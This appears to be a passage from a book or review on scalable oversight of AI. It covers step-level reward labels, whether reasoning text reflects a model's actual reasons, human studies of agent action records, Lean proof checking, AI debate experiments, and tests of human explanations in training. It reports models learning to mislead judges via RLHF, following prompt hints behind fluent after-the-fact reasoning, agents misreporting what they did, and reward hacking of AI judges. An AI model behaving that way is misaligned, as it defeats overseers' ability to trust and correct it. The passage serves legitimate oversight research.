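Step labels from people are expensive, so later projects have mostly used substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several, including Math-Shepherd, which judges a step by having a model finish the solution from that point several times. If six of eight attempts reach the correct answer before a step is added and only one of eight does afterwards, the step is probably bad.

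This method needs a known answer but no labeller. It measures whether a step helps the model succeed, not whether the step is valid. A valid step that leads into a difficult calculation can get a low score, and a false step can get a high one if the model usually recovers from it.

Other projects have a language model label the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) did this for a system that searches for documents before answering. The research team labelled 50 of the system's attempts by hand and agreed with the model on 84 per cent of steps. In the paper's audits, agreement varied with the type of step. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the model had to decide whether a passage added useful new information.

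*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a model in training can exploit a model trained to judge its steps, as it can any other learned judge. It also notes that, unlike in mathematics, it is often unclear whether an AI agent's individual action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

### Sound reasoning and the model's actual reasons

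A labeller who finds every step correct knows that the argument is sound, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer. Similarly, a grader's reason for an answer may differ from what led to her judgment. For a mathematics problem, soundness is enough, because a proof is valid however the model came up with it. But some developers also read a model's reasoning text to find out what led to its answer, and checking that the argument is sound can't tell them, for example, whether a chatbot recommended a drug because of the patient's symptoms or because the prompt contained a hint.

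Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. They used texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence from a text, kept the rest, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version differed in meaning, the later sentence depended on the deleted one.

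Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and participants had to choose the only earlier sentence whose deletion changed the target. They also saw how the target would begin after the deletion. On average, participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. Even on questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40 per cent of the time.

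One question shows why the task was so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence in the reasoning text gives that distance, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the problem also states it. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to consider what it should find first.

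A reader who chose the sentence with the distance would have understood the argument. The low scores therefore show that the logical order of an argument is a poor guide to which sentences influenced the model's writing, not that people can't check whether such reasoning is sound. The problems were easy enough that the models solved all of them, and the result might differ on problems where a model depends more on its written reasoning. Participants already did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38 per cent) than with Qwen3 (21 per cent).

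Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied harder problems and measured how much each step affects the final answer. They had the model continue from each point in its reasoning 50 times and counted how often it reached the same answer as in the original text:

importance of a step = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

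In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made "an error in the problem setup", and later that the error might be "in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first remark didn't change the probability of reaching the final answer. The second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent, because it led the model to a wrong sign.

In this study, language models rather than people tried to identify the important steps. Only about 2 per cent of steps in a small model's solutions changed the probability by clearly more than ten percentage points. The researchers trained several judges to find these steps and checked the 0.5 per cent that each judge rated most important. On problems similar to the training data, 55 to 60 per cent of these choices were correct when the solution ended in a wrong answer, but only 8 to 16 per cent were correct when it ended in a right one. The researchers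 suggest that mistakes may be easier to recognise than the steps that lead to success. The judges may also have learned a shortcut, since many wrong answers first appear in the last step.

A step that scores as unimportant on this measure can still be logically necessary. If a model always solves a problem correctly, no single step raises its chance of success, even though the argument would be invalid without some steps. The measure is therefore useful for finding reasoning that came after the answer was settled, rather than for identifying the steps an argument needs.

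Du and colleagues used it this way on 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most readers had blamed the author. Without a hint, 58 per cent of the model's responses contained at least one important step. When the prompt suggested that the author wasn't to blame, the model followed the suggestion 95 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of responses contained an important step. Most of the reasoning after a hint made little difference to the verdict, but a grader might find nothing wrong with it, just as the interviewers in the face experiment heard fluent reasons for choices that people had never made.

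### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Explanations can also make people's verdicts worse. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading GPT-4o's argument for it, against it, or both. The argument against the correct answer, "bedroom", was that many people share their bedrooms and might not have a radio there.

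The table shows the average ratings. The ratings without an argument come from an earlier study of the same questions.

| Argument shown | Social situations: correct answer | Social situations: wrong answer | General knowledge: correct answer | General knowledge: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| For the answer | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Against the answer | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
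| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Arguments for an answer made it seem more plausible if it was wrong but, surprisingly, less plausible if it was correct. Palta and colleagues suggest that people may become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. Arguments against correct answers lowered their ratings by more than a point.

Without arguments, correct answers scored almost two points higher than wrong ones. With any of the arguments, the difference was at most about one and a half points, so the ratings became a worse guide to which answer was correct. The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation and only described circumstances that might apply. People needed no expertise to judge these questions, but a grader working outside her field would have less knowledge to help her resist a bad argument.

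A reward model can learn to value how persuasive an explanation is. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) examined which qualities of a model's reasoning predict that people will prefer it, mainly on mathematics and logic questions. Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the best predictors. Plausibility meant that the reasoning sounded right, whether or not it was true. Language models scored most of the qualities, and the three lead authors scored a sample, so the study doesn't cleanly separate sounding right from being right. Fitting a reward model to these preferences wouldn't teach it to separate them either.

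Wen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the model convinced them more often but didn't give more correct answers. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming problems. Rewarding approval made the model more misleading, though its developers hadn't intended this, because a better defence of a wrong answer also earns approval.

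### Checking what an agent did

For AI agents that browse the web or write software, the text to check is a record of their actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use these records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

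In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In another task, the record listed three items in a shopping cart and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

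The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist. The tasks also differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and one explained, "I could follow a similar process as it did."

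For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the original one. They also recognised wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original.

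The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based the handmade checklists on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent reported meeting it, even when it hadn't. Twelve participants are too few to measure a small improvement in accuracy, but the study gives developers no reason to treat people's confidence as a sign that a display works.

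Better displays can still help people find errors. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about ten records of real coding sessions. The paper reports that participants located errors and their causes more accurately and quickly with a visual display than with the agent's ordinary text output. But a display can't show a fact that is missing from the record, such as an official ticket price on a page the agent never opened.

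People at work may also check less than participants in a study. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews with 17 developers, who said they oversaw agents mostly through spot checks and rules of thumb. In a smaller study of four software engineers, attention declined as the task went on. When an action has serious consequences, checking the actual result, for example by looking in the participant's shopping cart, is safer than reading the agent's description.

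### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, and for some properties of software, a program can check the steps instead of a person. Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to verify. The program accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules. It checks every step of a 10,000-step proof equally strictly, and persuasive wording has no effect. The table of accumulating errors no longer applies, since the checker doesn't miss a fixed share of wrong steps.

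Lean can also provide the step labels that people used to supply. *LeanPRM* uses these labels to train a model that checks proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean can't process. The trained model can still make mistakes, but its training labels depend less on people's opinions of whether a step looks right.

What Lean certifies is that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person must still confirm that this statement means what she intended. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never pays out more than an account contains. A model writes the requirement as

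balance − payment ≥ 0

and treats both amounts as natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero upwards. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is therefore true for every possible payment. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, while the software could still pay out £5 from an account containing £3. The requirement should have been

payment ≤ balance

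The reviewer now has to read only one statement and the definitions it uses, instead of a whole proof. But someone who knows banking and not Lean would probably approve the first version, because the two versions mean the same thing in ordinary arithmetic. She could catch the mistake by taking a case that should violate the requirement, such as a balance of 3 and a payment of 5, and checking in Lean whether the statement still holds.

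## Asking people to judge between opposing arguments

No program can check most chatbot answers the way Lean checks a proof. Another way to help a human judge is to have a second model argue against the first one's answer. For example, if the first model quotes a leaflet to support taking ibuprofen with food, the second could quote the leaflet's warning about blood thinners. The judge would see the warning without having to suspect that it was missing.

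### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method. Two copies of a model answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so training favours arguments that beat an opponent. To save human time, a reward model trained on people's verdicts can judge most of the debates. The trained model can then answer questions without debating.

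"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising someone on where to go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument until one side has no reply, without ever seeing a full list of each place's advantages.

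The judge only has to recognise which of two explanations holds up against the other side's objections, without explaining anything or finding the flaw in an argument herself. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one setting to another.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate could settle a question far too large for the judge to check alone. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The debater must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 78,500. At least one count is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is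 prime.

Irving and colleagues prove that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the judge could settle only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. The proof doesn't show that people can judge ordinary arguments, which may never narrow to a point as simple as whether one number is prime.

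### First experiments with people

The first experiments were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, and each selected up to three short passages as support. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times as large if that answer was wrong.

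The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with the selected passages, or the story with both the passages and the arguments. On about half the questions, the wrong answer was one that most hurried readers had chosen and that most careful readers had named as the most tempting alternative. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0 per cent with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the passages, and 71.7 per cent with the arguments as well. The passages helped, but adding arguments that explained how they supported each answer did not improve accuracy further. Of 91 judges who completed a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and some after finding them misleading.

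The writers had worked independently, so neither argument responded to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did no better than people who saw no arguments.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success when they hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story and argued in writing for opposite answers. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer seemed and could ask questions or end the debate.

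Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. This consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, which can teach a model to sound truthful when annotators can't tell true answers from false ones.

They scored judges with the formula

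score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Suppose she continues twice and ends 80 per cent sure. She scores −0.42 if she is right and −2.42 if she is wrong. Giving each answer 50 per cent at the start scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by declaring a tie at once.

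Judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40 per cent of the time. Most mistakes in debates had causes other than deception. In 46 per cent of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could expose a lie.

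Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. In consultancy, they were right 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it argued for the correct one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions and hidden stories, with stronger models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no arguments. When other language models judged, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 per cent.

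Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive by having one model write up to 16 versions of each argument and another pick the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A persuasive explanation on its own can easily mislead, as the experiments on single explanations showed. In these debates, extra persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more, probably because the story contained better evidence for that answer.

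### What verified quotations do

In both experiments with hidden stories, software marked the quotations that matched the story exactly. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only those. Part of the judge's work then becomes checking whether the quoted words support the answer, rather than deciding whether a debater is honest about what the story says. Irving and colleagues had pointed out that debate needs something like this, because two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

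Genuine quotations can still mislead a judge if key evidence is left out. In the study by Michael and colleagues, consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, 402 characters compared with 362. Yet in 52 per cent of the mistaken verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. GopherCite had the same weakness. In a debate, the opponent has read the same text and can quote what the other debater leaves out.

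The judges also weren't simply piecing the story together from quotations. The average debate revealed only 3.5 per cent of it.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges rarely have opinions about an unfamiliar science fiction story. In 91 per cent of the debates Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began between 45 and 55 per cent sure of an answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o served as the debaters and consultants, and could cite reference sources.

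Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Mainstream judges and sceptics each gained about seven points from debate, but consultancy lowered accuracy from 63 to 56 per cent among mainstream judges and raised it from 59 to 64 per cent among sceptics. The advantage of debate over consultancy was therefore large for mainstream judges and not statistically significant for sceptics.

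Consultants often talked judges out of correct answers. Judges who began with the right answer still held it afterwards only 49 per cent of the time when the consultant argued against it. Among mainstream judges, 23 per cent of consultancies ended with the judge switching from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 9 per cent of debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate on subjects most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and decided the idea wasn't viable. After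 reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again.

Among 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.61 per cent (p = .028). About 21 per cent switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 per cent switched from right to wrong. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

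Another 89 people read a debate and answered a question about a different part of the same topic. After the debate about the American ban, for example, the new question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.56 per cent before the debate to 58.43 per cent afterwards, but the gain was not significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). This gain is too uncertain to establish that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, though Carro and colleagues suggest that it does, because this group finished about as accurate as the people who answered the question they had seen debated.

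Even the significant result is weaker than it looks, because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and well below guessing, so it had more room to improve. A developer who wants labels also cares more about final accuracy than about improvement. With groups this small, chance could easily explain both the nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy and the difference between 57.61 per cent and guessing.

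Combining several people's verdicts worked better. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.83 per cent before the debate to 65.28 per cent afterwards. Discussing a debate in small groups did not itself make people more accurate. Asking three people to judge separately and counting their votes is simpler and seems at least as good.

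### When the model is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a fair comparison for a debate between one right and one wrong answer, but does not represent a capable chatbot well. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it considers correct. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used this harder comparison in two studies, with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

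In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with the model. Half first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This group got 73 per cent right and the others 69 per cent, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75 per cent. On questions the model got wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

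The second study tested research advice instead of opposing arguments. Each of 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning on 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. Half also received a list of points GPT-4 suggested looking up. Those with the list got 73 per cent right, and those without it got 74 per cent. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested points would help a non-expert find the correct answer. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 per cent, and two of them did better than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers.

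After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. They suggest that finding support for any claim in the answer may have made people more confident in its conclusion. Someone checking the advice to take ibuprofen could confirm that it relieves back pain and that food protects the stomach, and become more convinced without learning about warfarin.

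The same bias could affect a debate if the judge knows or can guess which answer the model favours. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy. Asking a model whether it is safe is an obvious case, because the judge can guess its answer before the debate.

The results of Rahman and colleagues show how much depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Their judges ended with the correct answer in 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant was right and 37 per cent when the consultant was wrong. If the consultant is right in a share q of cases, the judges' expected accuracy is

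accuracy = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

If the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, judges would be correct about 61 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent for debate. If it argues for the right answer three quarters of the time, judges would be correct 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they accepted every answer it gave. People might trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, which would change both figures.

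Debate can be worth using even when it doesn't improve overall accuracy. Labels that only repeat a model's own answers can't correct it, even if 75 per cent of them are right. Training depends on how often the judge notices that the model is wrong, and opposing arguments seemed to help judges notice this.

### Debates with models as judges

Developers would need models to judge most training debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether debate makes these judges' reward labels more accurate. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and both debaters chose the positions they defended.

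Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of five pairs of models, and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, which matters because a wrong solution that passes earns a reward. The critics in these pairs were better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' objections, for example by working through an input that made the code fail. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often reported the objection without checking it. Five pairs are too few to show that these two conditions always decide the outcome.

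Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave almost all the benefit, much as trained critics helped contractors find bugs. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7 per cent of the time with debate, 62.0 per cent with separate arguments for each answer, and 56.7 per cent with a single consultant. Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from seeing arguments for both answers.

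Model judges had mixed results in the study by Carro and colleagues. Among judges assigned no beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent after debate, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Large models had probably already learned many of the facts, so debate could give them little new information.

Training can also teach models to exploit a judge's errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts, using mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The model being trained was stronger than its judge, and in ordinary training it quickly learned to win approval for wrong answers. Debate added a critic, and the judge remained accurate throughout training. But the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead unless the training restricts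 what the model and critic can do.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the four experiments in which people judged both debates and consultancies, leaving out the one with GPT-4 as debater. Figures are percentages of correct answers. Where the third column has two figures, they are for the consultancy group and the debate group before they saw any arguments.

| Subject | What the judge saw | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
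|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters | Arguments and verified quotations | About 50 (guessing) | 74 | 84 |
| Stories, model debaters | Arguments and verified quotations | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| COVID-19 claims | Arguments citing sources | 61 and 63 | 60 | 70 |
| Little-known technologies | Arguments only | 51 and 41 | 49 | 58 |

Judges were most accurate when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see and software verified the debaters' quotations from it. The quotations gave judges information they lacked and could trust. When Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves, opposing arguments did not make them more accurate, though those judges also had limited time.

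Without such quotations, a judge may be unable to settle a factual dispute. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side wrote that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other that no aircraft could reliably carry passengers at such speeds. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had no way to tell which was right, because the researchers had told participants not to look anything up. The experiments also differ in their questions, debaters and judges, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to quotations.

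Some researchers doubt that models should argue for assigned sides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two expert models that already disagree should instead try to work out the truth together, with a weaker judge consulting them. Neither model would have to defend a known falsehood, but the judge would lose some protection if both experts settled on the same mistake.

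### Which explanations become easier to judge

Debate helps people most with finding and checking evidence. The judge doesn't have to search a long document or notice what a quotation leaves out, because the opponent has a reason to find the missing text and a program can confirm that the quotation is accurate.

Debate helps less with explanations of mechanisms. An opponent can direct the judge to the weakest step in an explanation, but she still needs a way to settle the dispute about that step. Many medical disputes, unlike the one about primes, don't end in a check she can do herself. Suppose the chatbot replies that a single dose of ibuprofen affects platelets too little to matter, and the opponent says that even one dose is dangerous. A judge who knows no pharmacology can only choose the account that sounds better, unless one side can show her a source she trusts.

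None of these experiments asked people to judge between rules. An opponent could show that a rule is bad with one counterexample, such as an answer that passes the rule about blood thinners by adding a vague warning in its last line. If the opponent finds none, the rule may still fail on cases neither side considered. The verdict of a debate also labels only one answer, so a developer who wants a rule for judging other answers would still have to ask someone to write it.

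## Testing whether the explanations added anything to the labels

Overseers spend time on explanations, whether they highlight phrases, write sentences or draft rules. A developer who has paid for a few thousand explanations can test whether they were useful by training several copies of a model on the same task and changing only the training data. The table lists five comparisons to run.

| Compare human explanations with | If the human explanations do no better |
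|---|---|
| Labels alone | The model learned nothing from them, or the training method couldn't use them |
| More labels for the same money | The developer should have bought labels |
| The same explanations, shuffled between items | It doesn't matter what an explanation says about its own item |
| Sentences that only restate the label | The explanations contained no useful reasons |
| Explanations written by a model | The developer could have generated them cheaply |

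### Labels alone

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat an explanation as a message from a teacher to a student. The student, usually a model, trains on items with the teacher's labels and then predicts the teacher's labels for new items. If A is the share of new items on which the two agree, then

value of the explanations = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them)

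The student never sees explanations for the new items, so it can improve only by learning something during training that carries over.

The researchers tried this with the highlighted film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had collected. The student model was BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. Training pushed its attention (the weights that control how much it draws on each word) towards the highlighted phrases. The table shows the percentage of new reviews it labelled correctly.

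| Training reviews | Labels only | Labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 81.5 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 83.1 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 84.0 |

The same highlights did not help at first when the student learned to predict them as a second task. With 600 reviews, its accuracy was 75.2 per cent, slightly below its accuracy with labels alone. A developer who finds no gain should therefore try another training method before concluding that the explanations are worthless.

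Pruthi and colleagues also damaged the highlights by randomly unmarking words. The more they unmarked, the less accurate the student tended to be (a correlation of −0.72). This check is useful because a real benefit should shrink as the explanations get worse.

In another experiment, 30 crowd workers in three groups played the student and tried to predict a model's labels. Workers who had seen randomly chosen highlights predicted 75 per cent correctly, compared with 68 and 69 per cent for those who had seen highlights from two established methods. None of the differences was significant, so they could be due to chance.

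The labels need a control too, because asking annotators to explain can improve their labels. Asking crowd workers for a supporting passage made their ratings of web pages more accurate, even when researchers ignored the passages. A developer should therefore train one model on labels from annotators who were never asked to explain, and another on labels from annotators who did explain, with the explanations removed. If the second model does better, asking for explanations improved the labels, whether or not the explanations themselves are useful for training.

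### Inputs, targets and priors

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three ways to use an explanation. Training looks for model settings θ that are probable given the items X and their labels Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) × p(θ)

An explanation can be part of the input X that the model reads, or part of the target Y that the model learns to write, like the sentences in e-SNLI. It can also change the prior p(θ), which describes what kinds of model are plausible before training. Labelling rules and contrast examples made from highlights both work as priors.

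Hase and Bansal preferred to give the model explanations as inputs, but new items don't come with explanations. Their system therefore searched the training data for explanations of similar items and showed those to the model.

To find out when this works, they invented a task with sequences of 20 numbers. One sequence begins 962, 1, and its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The 1 means that the label depends on the first pair, 80 and 40, so the label is 1 if the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. A 2 would have meant comparing 17s with 27s. There were 500 codes like 962, each with its own four numbers and ten training sequences.

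With 5,000 explained sequences, the model's accuracy was above 98 per cent, about 37 points higher than without explanations. Even 50,000 unexplained sequences produced only 87 per cent. But small changes made the method fail. When the researchers removed the code from the sequences, the system could no longer find the right explanations and accuracy fell to 55 per cent. When the explanation contained only the two numbers to compare, accuracy was about 75 per cent. A person would find that version clearer, but the model had no way to identify the two extra numbers as instructions.

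The method produced no significant gain on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between people and things mentioned in a sentence. Hase and Bansal used RoBERTa, a model from 2019. They predicted that later, better models would already have learned more of what an explanation could provide, but would also be better at interpreting explanations.

### More labels for the same money

On TACRED, one of the two relation datasets, doubling the number of labelled sentences from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while explanations made no significant difference. The comparison was uneven because the dataset had only 169 explanations. Still, it shows why a gain over labels alone isn't enough to justify collecting explanations, since more labels might produce a larger gain.

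The film reviews allow a fairer comparison. The student was about as accurate with 600 highlighted reviews (81.5 per cent) as with 1,200 that were only labelled (81.1 per cent). Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, so for them the two methods were about equally good uses of time. The slowest annotator would have done better to label more reviews without highlighting.

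### Shuffled explanations

Training on explanations can improve a model even if the model learns nothing from their content. For example, the extra text may keep the model from overfitting the training labels, or let it do more computation before it answers. To test for this, researchers can pair each item with an explanation written for a different item, which keeps the extra text but removes its connection to the item.

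Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues ran this test in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) on models that find paths through mazes. The explanations were records of a search algorithm's steps, which the models learned to write out before giving a path. Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0 per cent of mazes. Adding correct records raised this to 79.9 per cent, and adding records swapped between mazes raised it to 83.3 per cent. The first two figures alone would have suggested that the content of the records produced a gain of 70 points.

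The content of the explanations did matter in a similar test on synthetic school mathematics. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to write worked solutions before their answers. On problems no longer than those in training, accuracy was 100 per cent with correct solutions, 87.6 per cent with answers alone and 81.7 per cent with solutions swapped between problems. On the longest of these problems, the figures were 98.8, 24.7 and 19.9 per cent.

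Programs generated the explanations in both experiments, and most of the models were tiny, though Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters. The experiments' opposite outcomes suggest that a developer can't rely on results from another task and has to run the test on her own data.

The mathematics results also show why the labels-only model is still needed. Swapped solutions made the models worse than no solutions did, so comparing correct solutions only with swapped ones would overstate their benefit as 18 points instead of 12. Shuffling only some of the data can also be misleading. In the mazes, swapping a small share of the records lowered accuracy, but swapping most or all of them raised it again.

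Shuffling human explanations across the whole dataset creates another problem, because it attaches reasons for one label to items with a different label. A developer can avoid this by also running a version that shuffles explanations only among items with the same label. If a model trained on the original explanations outperforms one trained on this version, it learned something from how the explanations fit their particular items.

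Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, tried a related control on a 7-billion-parameter model that rated conversations for qualities such as naturalness. They replaced the explanations, which other models had written, with random words. Words from the dictionary helped little, but words from the original explanations consistently produced better ratings than labels alone. The original explanations did best. Some of the random words came only from explanations of conversations with the same score, so they could have contained hints about the label.

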